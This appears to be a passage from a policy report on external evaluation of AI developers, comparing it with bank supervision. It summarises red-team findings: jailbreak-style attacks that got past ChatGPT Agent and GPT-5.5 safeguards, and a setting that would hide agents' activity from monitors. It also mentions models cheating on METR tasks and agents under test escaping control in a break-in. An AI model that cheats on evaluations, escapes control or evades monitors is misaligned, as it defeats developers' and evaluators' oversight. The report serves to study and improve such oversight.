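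Federally chartered savings banks in the region began putting more money into risky property lending. By the end of 1985, such lending made up a share of their assets about 7 percentage points higher than the trend at similar institutions elsewhere would suggest. A typical savings bank's net worth was about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half of that extra money would have left it with no net worth. Kandrac and Schlusche concluded in the version published in 2021 that the reduced oversight made banks more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent banks.

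At the start of 1986, other regions lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign, and the additional risk-taking stopped. Commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar pattern. The oil industry does not explain the result either, since savings banks in Arkansas took more risk than those in Missouri, and neither state produced much oil.

The visiting supervisors had no previous knowledge of the banks, which suggests that much of their effect came from observation itself. Evaluators at an AI developer might similarly discourage shortcuts without knowing the systems as well as its engineers do. But the visitors represented an agency that could remove managers, and embedded evaluators have no such power. Savings banks were also gambling with insured deposits, and a risky property loan is much easier to recognise than a risky training run.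 The study also compares some supervision with almost none, so it doesn't show whether a developer that already hosts six evaluators should admit a seventh.

Supervisors may also be more helpful when they are near the firms they oversee. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found that banks took more risks after their local supervisory office closed, and failed more often in the 2008–2009 crisis. They attribute part of the difference to the loss of advice from nearby supervisors, which had improved the banks' returns relative to their risks.

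### Repairs that developers credit to government testers

Most of the evidence about AI comes from the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described work with government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI.

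CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its users. It built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's post. UK AISI had also been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May, with tools unavailable to the public.

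Anthropic gave both governments access to its systems at several stages of development. It also gave the testers internal security information and data from its classifiers, and changed its defences after seeing their results, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Outsiders can also improve a developer's own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the review took several weeks and changed how the company trained the model for the test. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had rejected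 and why, which makes this account more informative than a list of only the recommendations it adopted.

In all these cases, the company being tested is reporting on its testers, and it has little reason to mention flaws it did not fix. The AI Security Institute, which depends on both companies for access, welcomed the September posts and referred readers to them. Private evaluators' accounts are not fully independent either. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though payment never depends on their results, and it reviews and approves what they publish.

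Some published findings are more credible because they are less flattering to the developer. UK AISI found a single pattern of attack that made GPT-5.5 help with all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers had built the attack tool with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the result and recommends testing safeguards against equally well-equipped attackers. Together with METR's findings at Anthropic, these accounts are good evidence that outsiders find faults that developers then repair, though nobody knows how many incidents the repairs have prevented.

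### Tests that end too early

Testers may find few vulnerabilities because they have too little time. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT Agent for 40 hours and found only three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. It still criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, because a single failure in that monitoring could defeat the whole defence. This criticism may have been more valuable than the three vulnerabilities.

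Computing power limits tests in a similar way. UK AISI measured how well models could attack simulated computer networks. When it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59%. A tester limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger. Performance was still improving at 100 million, so even the larger test gave only a minimum estimate of it.

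Evaluators who start with good access can also lose some of it later. In September 2026, eWeek reported that Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations and had not let UK AISI test it before release. The institute could still find faults later, but not in time to influence the safeguards before launch.

### Five ways to get in the way

#### Taking safety staff away from their work

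Charnock and colleagues expect an embedded assessment to take up the time of engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers throughout. They think the benefits substantially outweigh this burden but give no figures. No developer appears to have published how many staff weeks an assessment took. The burden may be greater for evaluators than for developers, because an organisation that sends people to work on site may have to take them off tests of new models.

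Standard contracts would save some of this time. Developers could also use the same evidence in reports they must already file, such as the summaries of risks from internal use that California requires. Publishing the hours both sides spent on each assessment would take almost no effort, and the next developer could plan for them.

#### Moving effort to whatever the overseer measures

Safety staff who know that an evaluator will score one monitor may improve that monitor and neglect the others. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors showed a similar bias by checking the bank's procedures for managing its cash more closely than the cash itself. There is no direct evidence yet that safety teams at AI developers have shifted their work this way.

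AI scores are easy to misread. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours when reviewers excluded cases where the model had cheated. If a law imposed burdensome duties on models that scored above 10 hours, the developer and the evaluator would have strong reason to argue about what counts as cheating.

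Evaluators can address this problem by choosing what to examine only after they arrive, partly at random, and by reading some of the raw records behind every score. The developer's staff then cannot tell in advance which monitor to make look good. Less oversight would not solve the problem. The savings banks that had lost their supervisors used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital, the number regulators cared about most.

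#### Making people afraid to write things down

An honest record of a safety failure helps engineers fix the problem, but it also helps anyone who later sues the company. Capital One tried to keep a consultant's report on a data breach private by hiring the consultant through its lawyers. The attempt failed because the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for its business anyway. Sharing the report with about 50 employees and four regulators, which the court also noted, had made it more useful but harder to protect.

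The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with data breaches, and found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, limit who sees the findings, or write no report at all. This is the best evidence that legal risk damages safety work, but it comes from cybersecurity, and no comparable research on AI developers exists. AI developers' lawyers have probably noticed, however, that California's lawsuit quotes OpenAI's own incident report.

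Embedded evaluators' notes add to this exposure. Charnock and colleagues point out that while assessments remain voluntary, careful companies take on this risk and companies that refuse evaluators avoid it. Legally requiring every developer to undergo assessments would remove the careful companies' disadvantage.

Two American laws offer partial models for protecting records. A bank can give confidential legal documents to its federal supervisor without losing the right to withhold them from others. In aviation, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the facts its investigators collected remain available. An AI law could likewise protect an evaluator's analysis and recommendations but not the logs and transcripts. If it protected those too, a developer could hide embarrassing evidence by giving it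 to an evaluator, and people harmed by an incident might be unable to prove their case.

#### Answering the same question many times

Overlapping inquiries followed the July break-in, but it is unclear how much of the burden falls on safety engineers and how much on lawyers.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports producing evidence that several overseers can reuse. The company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. Overseers would do better to share logs and test results than conclusions, since an overseer that adopts another's conclusion also takes on any mistakes in it.

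Banking supervisors also divide the work. The Federal Reserve and state supervisors take turns examining some state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion of assets, and examine the larger ones together. But Kandrac and Schlusche cite research showing that banks put off corrections while the more lenient supervisor is in charge. Joint examinations would therefore suit AI developers better, and would be easy to arrange with so few companies to oversee.

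#### Leaving safety to someone else

No study has tested whether staff at an AI developer check less carefully when they expect an outsider to catch their mistakes. In another field, three organisations signed off the Nimrod safety case without examining it properly, which suggests this could happen. The savings banks are evidence against it, because their managers did not become more careful to compensate when supervisors left.

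Oversight may discourage deliberate risk-taking while also making honest staff less watchful. A developer can test for the second effect by planting faults in its systems during weeks when no evaluator is present and recording whether its own staff notice them. If they notice fewer each time, the developer has begun to depend on the evaluators and should keep them away from routine alerts.

### When an assessment pays for itself

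Some of these costs and benefits fit into a simple calculation. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an assessment takes 30 weeks of the developer's staff time at $20,000 a week, or $600,000. It has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw that the developer would otherwise have missed, and the developer repairs 80% of such flaws in time. An unrepaired flaw has a 5% chance of causing an incident, which would cost $100 million. The expected saving is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $800,000, so the expected net gain is $200,000.

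The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 20 to 40 weeks | From a gain of $400,000 to nothing |
| Chance of finding a serious flaw | 10% to 40% | From a loss of $200,000 to a gain of $1 million |
| Cost of an incident | $30 million to $300 million | From a loss of $360,000 to a gain of $1.8 million |
| Chance that the flaw would cause an incident | 0.5% to 20% | From a loss of $520,000 to a gain of $2.6 million |

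Within these ranges, the result depends most on the chance that an unrepaired flaw would cause an incident, and least on staff time, the burden that developers complain about. If the other assumptions hold, the assessment produces a net benefit only when that chance is above 3.75%.

Nobody can observe this number directly. If one in 80 of the cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents under test became as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, the chance would be 1.25%, and the assessment would break even only if an incident cost at least $300 million. This comparison is crude because dozens of the cases might share a single flaw, such as the lack of a monitor to stop them.

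The cost of an incident is almost as uncertain. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the break-in "temporarily slowed model development" and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but the company gave no amount in that statement. It also has a reason to describe its losses as heavy, since this suggests that it has already suffered for its mistake.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose $40 million of the $100 million loss falls on the developer and the rest on others, such as the company whose systems its agents broke into. The developer's expected saving is then only $320,000, so it would lose money on an assessment that has a net benefit overall. Governments supervise banks for the same reason, because bank managers do not bear the full cost of a failure. This reasoning supports a legal duty to host evaluators, or at least some public money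 for the work.

The calculation changes if the developer cannot hire more safety engineers at any price. It pays their salaries either way, so the assessment should be compared with the work they would otherwise have done in those 30 weeks. In the example, the assessment leads to a repair 16% of the time. It would be the better use of the engineers' time if they had a 10% chance of finding and repairing an equally serious flaw by themselves, but would make the company less safe if they had a 20% chance. The likelihood and cost of an incident no longer affect the choice, because they are the same for either flaw.

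The first assessment at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can find flaws that a company's staff have missed, at least at first. METR discovered that changing one setting would make the company's software misclassify its agents' activity, so that monitors would probably not check it. Anthropic's staff had not noticed this, despite working with the system for much longer. Later assessments may find less, either because the worst flaws are gone or because the evaluators have run out of ideas. Bringing in a new team for one assessment would show which explanation is right.
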